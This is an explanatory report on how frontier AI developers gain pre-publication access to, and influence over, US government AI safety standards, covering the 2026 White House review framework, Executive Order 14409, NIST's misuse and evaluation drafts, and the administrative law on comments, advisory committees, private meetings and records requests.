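# How frontier AI developers shape government safety standards before publication

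## Safety standards for frontier AI and who reads them in draft

A safety standard for frontier AI sets out what the developer of a highly capable AI model should test, protect or report. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments writing these standards often talk to the companies first, since few people outside them know how the models behave. A company in those talks may get pre-publication access, meaning it sees the text, in draft or finished, well before the public can.

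In the United States, a White House official said on 3 August 2026 that a voluntary framework for reviewing the most powerful AI models before release was complete. The White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the text with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting later reported. Uninvited companies and the public could not read it. Just before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House to ask what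 criteria it used to assess models, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

Accounts differ slightly on which developers got an early look at the document. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) relayed that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent, while Forlini's account includes smaller firms. All the accounts include the best-known developers. The document is known to be seven pages long because a nonprofit sued for it and the government listed it on 30 October, though it withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

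### What a standard settles

Any standard for frontier models needs to specify which models it covers, what testers look for, and what happens after a bad result.

It is hard to pin down which models are covered because the threshold shifts with every release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". President Trump ordered the White House framework in June through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of their hacking ability. The framework reportedly limits coverage to closed models that are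 state of the art and pose national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of either "state of the art" or "national security risk". How those terms are defined may matter more than anything else in the framework to a company whose next model is near the threshold.

The order's testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities. Other standards could extend to other areas, such as biological or chemical weapons. Axios reported that under the framework, the government may hold a model for up to 30 days in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and that the developer's own employees would have limited use of it during that time. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release. This makes the tests more realistic, but testers then find problems late, when the developer has the least room to fix the model.

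The order sets no penalty for a model that performs badly and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Press accounts of the framework describe no consequence either, and the final copy had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

### Frameworks, guidance, rules and statutes

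A standard's legal weight depends on its form. A company can decline a voluntary framework without breaking any law, though it may still face consequences. The Center for American Progress calls the White House framework voluntary "in name only". It notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which removed them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited preview and wrote that it did so at the government's request. The request therefore changed the launch, but the Center is inferring, reasonably, that OpenAI complied because it feared being treated like Anthropic.

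Agency guidance is technical advice that companies follow by choice. Its main American source is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that commonly publishes drafts and invites anyone to respond. NIST's unit for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Secretary created in 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute, according to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. CAISI drafts guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and signs voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page uses a longer name because the president ordered agencies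 in September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies were applying the change unevenly.

CAISI is small for such a list of tasks. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The center has also stopped publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* traced that to an instruction administration officials gave while carrying out the June order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed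 out that no statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, which helps explain why an administration can so easily rename or redirect it. For the White House framework, the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. It named the director of NIST, an agency used to publishing its drafts, only among the people to consult.

An agency makes a binding rule using powers Congress has already granted, and a company that breaks the rule faces penalties. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made its review mandatory without a new law or the use of such a power, and the order invokes none. Export controls are one existing power, but a Harvard Law Review essay describes them as a strained fit for AI models. In May 2025, the administration rescinded a rule that would have created an export control category covering model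 weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

A statute is the most binding of these forms and takes the longest to pass. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). In November, the tech policy coalition Chamber of Progress called on the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

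### Where a change is cheap

Work on a safety standard begins when someone puts a problem on the agenda, as happened in the United States in April 2026 when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking ability. Officials then write a first text and consult selected outsiders in private. In an open process, they next publish a draft for public comment, and anyone may respond in writing before the text becomes final. Officials then issue the final text and later revise it. The White House framework went from private consultation to a final text without a published draft or public comment.

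A policy is very easy to change early in drafting, because nobody outside has yet made plans around the text. The executive order also went through private consultation. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). That month's draft gave the government 90 days with a model before wider release. The president abandoned that draft, and the order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, as Tom's Hardware reported. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), counted only two notable differences between the versions, both in the section on frontier models. This does not prove that the companies asked for the cut, but it shows how easily a review period can shrink by two months while the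 text is still private.

A safety standard becomes harder to change once a draft is published. People who liked the old wording can see a change and object to it, and officials need a reason for it that they are willing to give in public. By the final text, several agencies have agreed on the wording, and reopening one clause can mean going back to all of them. Companies then set up secure test environments and fix release dates based on the standard, and a later revision can waste that work.

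Standards become harder to change over time, and how much harder depends on their form. Amending a statute takes another act of Congress. An unpublished voluntary framework is far easier to alter, because officials have no public text to amend and no notice to give. A day after the August meeting, Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, which it had just left out. A White House official told Axios in September that work with "industry stakeholders" on implementation was continuing. Companies still involved in that work may find late changes nearly as easy to secure as early ones.

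### Who has something at stake

Frontier developers want to know when they can release a model and what they must hand over first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developers that take part may work more closely with government agencies on security, but may also face harder questions about how they built and trained their models.

The position is less obvious for smaller developers and for companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nolan heard that their exclusion from the framework could spare them a hurdle while they catch up, or could push customers toward closed models that look "government-approved". The second possibility, which would favor established companies, is the more serious one if buyers do come to treat a review as a seal of quality. Not every company that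 supports open models was shut out, however, since Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all speak up for them and had people at the August meeting.

Businesses that build products on frontier AI models can lose access to them overnight. When the June export controls made Anthropic's models unavailable, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described uncertainty and disruption for customers everywhere. A standard that customers could read in advance would at least give them some warning.

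Policy may be settled before legislators see the text. If they had it earlier, they could question it at hearings or write a better law. Allied governments could gain or lose access to the newest models for their own defence. The June restriction barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), and it is still unclear whether any foreign government can qualify for early access under the framework.

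Independent researchers could use a published standard to judge AI safety claims. Those claims now rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they pick, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether those evaluations meet a government standard they have never read. The public bears the harm when a standard is weak and waits longer for useful products when it is needlessly burdensome.

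These parties differ in when and how fully they can read and respond to a draft. This difference is an access asymmetry. Early access alone does not establish regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own interests.

### Reading a draft, changing it, and using the model

"Early access" can mean three separate things in this debate, and a party may have one without the others.

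Reading a draft is the most limited form of involvement. The companies that saw the framework on 4 August could plan for the terms they remembered.

Being able to change the text matters more, and it requires a draft that is still open and an official who will consider edits. Companies had that chance earlier, when the White House shared a draft and they sent back marked-up edits. Which edits officials accepted, if any, is not public, so we know that companies had an opportunity to influence the framework but not whether they did. People can also press for changes to a text they haven't read, but it is harder. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Their letter dealt with process, since they could hardly propose better wording for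 definitions they had never seen.

Access to models runs in the opposite direction, from company to government. CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let its staff test models before deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements do not give the companies a right to see draft standards. Under the White House framework, the government and the developer also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to a covered model, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny found that 28 of the 30 records the government withheld in October were messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for this access. A bank or power company on such a list could be using an unreleased model without having read any of the framework that gave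 it access.

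## How companies comment on a government draft

An American company that wants to change a safety standard can respond to a published draft, join a government research consortium, advise through an official committee, or talk to officials privately. The law puts different duties on the agency in each case. A company can use several of these routes at once, and which ones it uses largely determines whether anyone else can read its requests.

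### Binding rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how federal agencies make binding rules. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone may send written comments, which the agency normally posts online. The agency must then explain the basis and purpose of its final rule. The Supreme Court said in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) that agencies must consider and respond to significant comments, so a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Courts also require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which limits how much officials can change the text after the public has seen it. The process often takes a year or more, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

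Much of AI policy falls outside this procedure. The act requires no comment period for interpretive rules or general statements of policy, which together cover most agency guidance. It also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and it lets agencies skip comment for good cause, such as an emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the 1946 act's rulemaking procedure and its provisions on court review, so the Commerce Department could restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026 without proposing anything first. Executive orders need no comment period either, because the Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the 1946 act.

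The exemption for guidance does not cover documents that an agency treats as binding. In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on monitoring air pollution for this reason. A developer could try the same argument against a voluntary testing framework if refusing to take part brought export controls, but it would be suing officials whose goodwill it may need for its next release.

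A company can fairly easily keep its influence out of the rulemaking record. It can make its case before the agency publishes a proposal, when there is usually no docket (the public file on a rule). It can comment through a trade association so that its own name doesn't appear. Or it can persuade the agency to issue guidance instead of a rule, which the agency can do without any legal duty to respond to comments.

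### Drafts that NIST publishes

Because NIST's guidance is voluntary, the act does not require the agency to ask for comments. NIST asks for them anyway, often before it has a draft. According to NIST (2024), the agency drew on responses to a December 2023 request for information for three of its AI drafts the following spring, and on a virtual workshop for a fourth.

Anyone may comment on a NIST draft, and the record can be more complete than in a rulemaking. In its *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), NIST promised to post all relevant comments that arrived on time and said it would not accept any submitted with a request for confidentiality. A company that wanted to protect trade secrets therefore had to leave them out of its comment or raise them elsewhere. NIST has no duty to answer comments, and a company that dislikes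 the final guidance can ignore it.

### The misuse guidelines, from one draft to the next

The document in that notice was NIST AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people will deliberately use AI models to cause harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for guidelines of this kind. The AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, released the first draft on 26 July 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The Federal Register notice followed on 8 August and comments closed on 9 September, so anyone who waited for the notice had 32 days to respond instead of 45.

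NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covered large general-purpose models that could help with tasks such as building biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. It set seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse before training a model to publicly reporting how they manage the risk. Each objective came with suggested practices and a list of documents that could show a developer had followed them.

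The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported nonprofit, sent NIST comments based on points its member firms agreed on. It asked NIST to say explicitly that developers should assess "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds beyond tools people already have. It also asked for a clearer distinction between a model and the product built around it, since products often have extra safeguards. It warned that publishing too much about safety tests could help attackers.

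The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for the marginal-risk standard. It argued that the draft put unrealistic responsibilities on model developers while leaving out everyone else in the supply chain, and that the draft could hold back open-source AI. It wanted NIST to make clear that developers need not publish the documents listed in the draft. SIIA, a software trade association, suggested that NIST label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance yet existed for carrying them out.

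NIST released a second draft on 15 January 2025, less than six months after the first, and took comments on it until 15 March. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency credited feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. That is a count of people, so the number of separate submissions may be different. The agency listed five main changes:

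- a new appendix on ways to measure misuse risk
- two more appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse
- more emphasis on marginal risk
- changes to make the guidelines useful to developers of open models
- advice for other companies in the AI supply chain

The last three match what the Chamber had asked for, and the Forum had also asked for the marginal-risk language. But NIST did not tie any change to a particular commenter, and another Commerce Department agency had already endorsed marginal risk in a report that both groups cited. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), advises developers to compare a new model with the tools that attackers already have, including existing models. Under that test, a dangerous model may add little marginal risk if a similar one is already on the market.

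Smaller edits also correspond to points in the letters. NIST now suggested testing a model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product, which partly addresses the Forum's point about models and products. It described the listed documents as useful for "internal record-keeping or external information sharing", which is close to the Chamber's reading. In a new footnote, NIST conceded that some objectives may not be fully achievable given the state of the science, much as SIIA had argued.

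NIST's list of main updates left out three other changes that loosened the text. First, in the July 2024 draft, NIST recommended that each developer identify a level of misuse risk it considers unacceptable and set a threshold for every type of threat. In the January 2025 draft, it instead recommended matching safeguards to expected capabilities, with the developer's risk tolerance as something to consider. Second, NIST had advised developers to rely on independent outside experts for red-teaming, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards, but it later made independence one of several factors in choosing a team. Third, NIST had told developers to decide whether to modify, delay or cancel a release if they could not manage its risk, but it left the word "canceled" out of the second draft.

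Neither the Forum nor the Chamber asked for any of these three changes in its letter. Other commenters may have, or NIST staff may have decided on them alone. Outsiders can't tell which from the announcement, but they can compare the two drafts and object. In its March 2025 *Comment on AISI's Second Draft*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked NIST to recommend that companies determine unacceptable risk levels before they measure risk, which is close to what the first draft had said.

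The same group was pleased that NIST had added detail on timelines in line with the group's earlier feedback. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, so commenting also benefited groups other than frontier developers. The guidelines seem to have stalled after that. The most recent status note, a March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), described the draft as still an active initiative as of August 2025.

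### What CAISI and NIST have opened since

CAISI has kept asking for comments under the Trump administration. On 8 January 2026 it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), about AI systems that act on a user's behalf. More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The institute's first takeaway was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. NIST has also published an overview of the responses to a CAISI request for information. No law required the overview, but it lets outsiders see how the agency understood the comments.

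Early in 2026 CAISI also released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks. CAISI took comments on it until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST (2026) reported that in December 2025 CAISI had brought together foreign counterparts and industry representatives in San Diego to identify best practices for automated evaluations, and that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft. A published draft can therefore follow a discussion that most commenters were not part of, although this account doesn't show that anyone in San Diego saw the text early.

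The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared on 24 November. It covers how to evaluate "uplift", or how much a model improves what people can do. NIST gave the public until 22 February to respond.

NIST runs a separate project called "zero drafts", which it announced in March 2025. Private standards bodies are slow, and many people affected by AI never take part in them, so NIST writes the first version of a standard with public input. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, revises the text through rounds of comment and submits the result to a standards body. NIST says the pilot covers two topics: how to document AI models and datasets for the public, and how to test and evaluate AI systems.

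The documentation draft is further along. NIST took comments on an outline from 12 September to 17 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*. It released the full draft in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) explained in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that NIST will send the final version to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. If that committee proposes it and the international body accepts it, the text will go through the usual consensus process and may change again.

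In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), NIST expected to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor. By July 2026 it expected to "contribute heavily", while remaining one voice among many. Either way, a company with staff on the standards committees gets a second chance to change the text. For a small developer or a university group, the public draft may be the only practical chance. Written submissions on the July draft become part of the public record. NIST also invited organisations to host listening sessions for spoken feedback, but did not commit to making that feedback public.

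Other NIST drafts from 2026 include a method for designing AI evaluations, open for comment until 6 October (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026), and a catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

Political pressure to move faster has not obviously shortened these comment periods. *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that, according to a NIST official, the administration's priority was speed and the agency was trying to change how it engages with stakeholders. Yet the uplift draft is open for 90 days, twice as long as the first misuse draft.

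The recent drafts deal mostly with how to test, describe and secure AI systems, whereas NIST's earlier AI 800-1 also addressed when a developer should hold a model back. The government's newest text on the period before release, the White House framework, never went out for comment.

### Consortia and research agreements

Companies can also help NIST develop its methods before there is a draft to comment on. They usually do this under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or data. Organisations that joined the consortium NIST set up around the AI Safety Institute had to sign one. NIST says its current AI consortium has six task groups on measurement and evaluation. It also lists a CAISI research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Organisations other than large companies can therefore take part, but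 they need NIST's acceptance and people to do the work.

Participants in NIST's AI consortium get regular contact with the officials who write guidance. In a presentation on the zero drafts, NIST listed the consortium as a source of input, along with email, listening sessions and a working group on AI standards. NIST also describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems, which makes such contact routine.

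The public sees much less of this joint work. Federal law bars the laboratory from disclosing a partner's confidential commercial information and lets it withhold certain jointly produced results for up to five years. The agency does not have to explain to outsiders how the work shaped a later draft. A company could therefore avoid making an argument in a public comment by presenting it as a technical finding within a project. If NIST then publishes a draft for comment, outsiders can still challenge the conclusion, but they may not know where it came from.

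### Advisory committees and the group-advice rule

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that industry groups were advising the government in private. The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice, if they include people from outside the government. Each group needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, normally open them to the public, and keep detailed minutes. Officials choose the members, but others can submit written comments.

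The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee worked this way in 2024. Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology September 23, 2024* (2024) reproduces a notice, published 17 days ahead, of a meeting that people could attend in person or online. Members of the public could write to the committee at any time, but NIST would not accept confidential comments, according to its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. An agency doesn't have to follow a committee's advice or, in general, reply to it. But when a presidential advisory committee makes a public report, the president has a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing.

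Officials can avoid these requirements by asking companies for advice one at a time. In Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton (1993), a case about President Clinton's health care task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the act covers people who give advice as a group, not those who give it as individuals. Government regulations contain a similar exception. If officials invite five developers to a meeting and ask each for its own edits to a draft, they probably have not created an advisory committee, even if all five request the same changes. They may have created one if they repeatedly bring the five back to agree on a common text.

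The distinction lets officials meet with several visitors without needing a charter each time, and they could hardly work otherwise. It also lets companies with the same interests give what amounts to joint advice without the act's safeguards, as long as nobody asks them to agree on it. The same court made the act easier to avoid in In re Cheney (2005), a case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force. The court held that when a committee formally consists only of federal officials, outsiders who take part count as members only if they have a vote or a veto.

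Even advice that a group openly gives together can fall outside the act if the group is independent of the government. In Public Citizen v. Department of Justice (1989), the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that regularly advised the department on judicial nominees, because the government had neither formed nor controlled the committee. By that reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum could have given NIST its 2024 consensus letter privately, but its views are public because it was answering a public request.

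### Private meetings

Officials drafting a standard may meet whomever they like, and they do not have to invite anyone else or explain why they reject a suggestion. These meetings leave little formal record. Companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports naming the agencies they contacted and the issues involved, but not what they asked for. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires the White House office that reviews draft regulations to disclose its meetings with outsiders about them. The requirement does not cover voluntary frameworks that are never sent to that office for review.

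Courts briefly took a stricter view of private contacts during rulemaking. In Home Box Office v. FCC (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington objected to extensive private lobbying over rules for pay television. It wrote that once an agency has proposed a rule, officials should avoid such conversations and put any that do occur in the public file. Later that year, a different panel was more lenient in Action for Children's Television v. FCC. The Federal Communications Commission had dropped plans to regulate children's programs after its chairman met privately with broadcasters, who agreed to tighten their own code. The judges disliked the process but let the decision stand.

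Sierra Club v. Costle (1981) is still the leading case. The Environmental Protection Agency had set emission standards for new coal-fired power plants, and environmentalists complained that the coal industry and its allies had lobbied officials heavily after the comment period closed. The court upheld the standards, reasoning that officials who make general policy need to hear from the people it affects. It found no ban on late meetings, but the Clean Air Act required a public docket for such rules, so the agency had to record conversations of central relevance to its decision. The court excused the agency from recording a meeting with President Carter because the public file supported the rule well enough without it.

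For AI standards, Costle mostly helps companies that want to talk privately with officials. The duty to record those conversations came from the Clean Air Act, and no comparable statute covers safety standards for frontier models. The rule in Costle also needed support in a public record that opponents could test in court, and a voluntary framework may have no such record.

### What a records request can reach

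Anyone, including people left out of these conversations, can request the documents afterward under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency has 20 working days to respond, but disputed requests often take months or years and end up in court. The act covers the Commerce Department, NIST and the other agencies that may hold copies, but not the president's immediate staff or White House offices that only advise the president.

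Three of the act's exemptions matter most for AI standards. Agencies can withhold properly classified information, which could include details of how the government tests a model's hacking ability. They can also withhold confidential commercial information that a company has given them. The Supreme Court widened this exemption in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). It ruled that information qualifies as confidential if the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, even without proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The information must also be commercial in itself, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in a 2023 case about suppliers of execution drugs. Details of an unreleased model would probably meet that test, but a company's opinion that 30 days is enough for government review might not.

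The remaining exemption covers the government's internal deliberations, including drafts and staff advice that come before a decision. Courts have sometimes extended it to outside consultants, reasoning that a hired expert works much like an employee. The Supreme Court limited that extension in Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association (2001). The department was deciding how to share scarce water in the Klamath River basin, and several Native American tribes had sent it their views, partly at its request. When an association of other water users asked for those documents, the department claimed they were internal. The Court unanimously rejected that claim because the tribes, unlike consultants, were speaking for their own interests, at the expense of others who wanted the same water.

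A frontier developer's edits to a standard that will govern its own products resemble the tribes' letters more than a consultant's report. The comparison is imperfect because the tribes were competing for a fixed supply of water, and a safety standard does not divide up anything so definite. Government lawyers could point to National Institute of Military Justice v. Department of Defense (2008), in which the Washington appeals court let the Pentagon withhold advice it had requested from outside lawyers on rules for military trials, but those lawyers had no business at stake. A requester should therefore have a good chance of obtaining a company's edits despite the deliberation exemption, although the agency could still black out commercial or classified passages.

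Even when a request for documents succeeds, the agency may have finished the standard by the time they arrive, and the requester can then only argue for a revision. The table compares what each route lets outsiders see and do while a draft is still open.

| Route | Openness | Speed | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking with public comment | Anyone may comment; the proposal and comments are public | Often a year or more | Yes, to significant comments |
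| NIST's published drafts | Anyone may comment; NIST puts written comments on the public record | Five weeks to three months for comments, then months of revision | None, though NIST may summarize comments or list its changes |
| Consortia and research agreements | Accepted partners only; much of the work can stay confidential | Varies with the project | Only what the agreement promises |
| Advisory committees | Officials choose the members; meetings and minutes are normally public | Weeks of notice before each meeting | Generally none; the president must report to Congress on public reports from presidential committees |
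| Private meetings | By invitation or request; often no public record | Days, or the same afternoon | None |

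## The White House framework of August 2026

The private meetings that led to the White House framework began before the president ordered one. In late April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release, which is roughly what the president ordered in June.

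The briefing on 19 May reached a wider group, including Reflection AI, a startup that builds open-weight models. Two days later President Trump decided not to sign the order. The draft leaked within days, as Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported. Outsiders could therefore compare it with the order he eventually signed, but they have not been able to make such a comparison for the framework.

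### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to create the classified hacking benchmark, with the threshold above which a model counts as covered, and to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". Through the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who get access next.

The order names only developers as partners in designing the framework, so officials who consulted companies were following the president's instructions. But the order does not limit consultation to the largest companies, and it does not require officials to publish the framework or keep it private.

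Under the order, the access period starts up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, who get it before the public does. Press accounts usually describe the period as up to 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, so a developer could provide access more than 30 days before public release.

The bar on licensing is also limited. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so officials can't cite that section as their power to demand a license. But the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, including export controls. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue officials who held a model for 40 days.

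### Two launches before there was a framework

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that foreign adversaries might use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Forlini reported that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned to the market.

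OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Instead it released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the limited release began.

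These launches worked much as the framework later would, with early government access, a short list of partners and then a wider release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already underway. On 21 July, Google said it too had given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. Officials had a good practical reason to consult Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which knew where the reviews had gone badly. A smaller developer expecting its first review might have raised different problems.

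The companies also had reason to want a written framework. In mid-June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration intervened case by case without clear rules. According to Noqta's *White House Nears Voluntary AI Release Framework With OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed Financial Times reporting, the framework would replace those improvised restrictions.

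### July, when companies could still change the text

In early July, the Financial Times reported that the government was negotiating voluntary standards with AI companies and might announce them within a week. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

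According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, the National Cyber Director's office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits. Axios also reported that the three had given feedback on a draft before the August deadline. These reports are the best evidence that any company had a chance to shape the framework itself, rather than the order behind it.

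The joint submission may raise an issue under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which covers advice from groups but not from individuals. If the White House asked the three companies for a common position, opponents could argue that it created an advisory committee without a charter or open meetings. That argument would be much weaker if the companies decided on their own to combine their edits. It is unclear from public accounts which happened.

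They also don't show which edits officials accepted. The July talks can be compared with the finished text on only a couple of points. In August, officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. Nolan wrote that this was roughly the position in July, so that part seems to have survived. Access for foreign governments was on the July agenda, but after the August meeting it was still unclear whether any would qualify. Officials may have dropped or postponed the subject, or the people who spoke to reporters may not have mentioned it.

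The announcement took a month instead of a week. As late as 29 July, it was still unsettled how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was really voluntary (Hess 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The finished text reportedly leaves the key terms undefined. Without the drafts, it is impossible to tell whether this is because the companies wanted the terms vague, the agencies disagreed or officials ran out of time.

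### 4 August, when more companies saw a finished text

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about "next steps". Only those three companies are known to have commented on the draft, and the larger group heard the details after the text was finished.

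The White House held staff-level meetings the next day. Nolan listed Google among the attendees, but Forlini, whose list included smaller firms, did not. Neither reporter listed xAI, which had signed an agreement with the Commerce Department in May to have its models tested. Both lists were open-ended, so xAI may have been there.

One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. That seems inconsistent with Forlini's account unless different companies attended different sessions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to "meetings" in the plural. The White House has not released an attendance list or explained how it chose whom to invite.

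Reporters also disagreed about what the largest developers already knew. Hours before the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. This appears to contradict the reports of a July draft, but both could be true if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had seen the draft but not the final version. The reports don't conflict about Meta, because none says it received the draft, and it may well have first seen the framework on 4 August.

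Attendees could not take scans or photographs, but it is not public whether they could take notes or had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. In *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Mitchell (2026) reports that, according to two sources, some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because the document would keep changing along with the technology.

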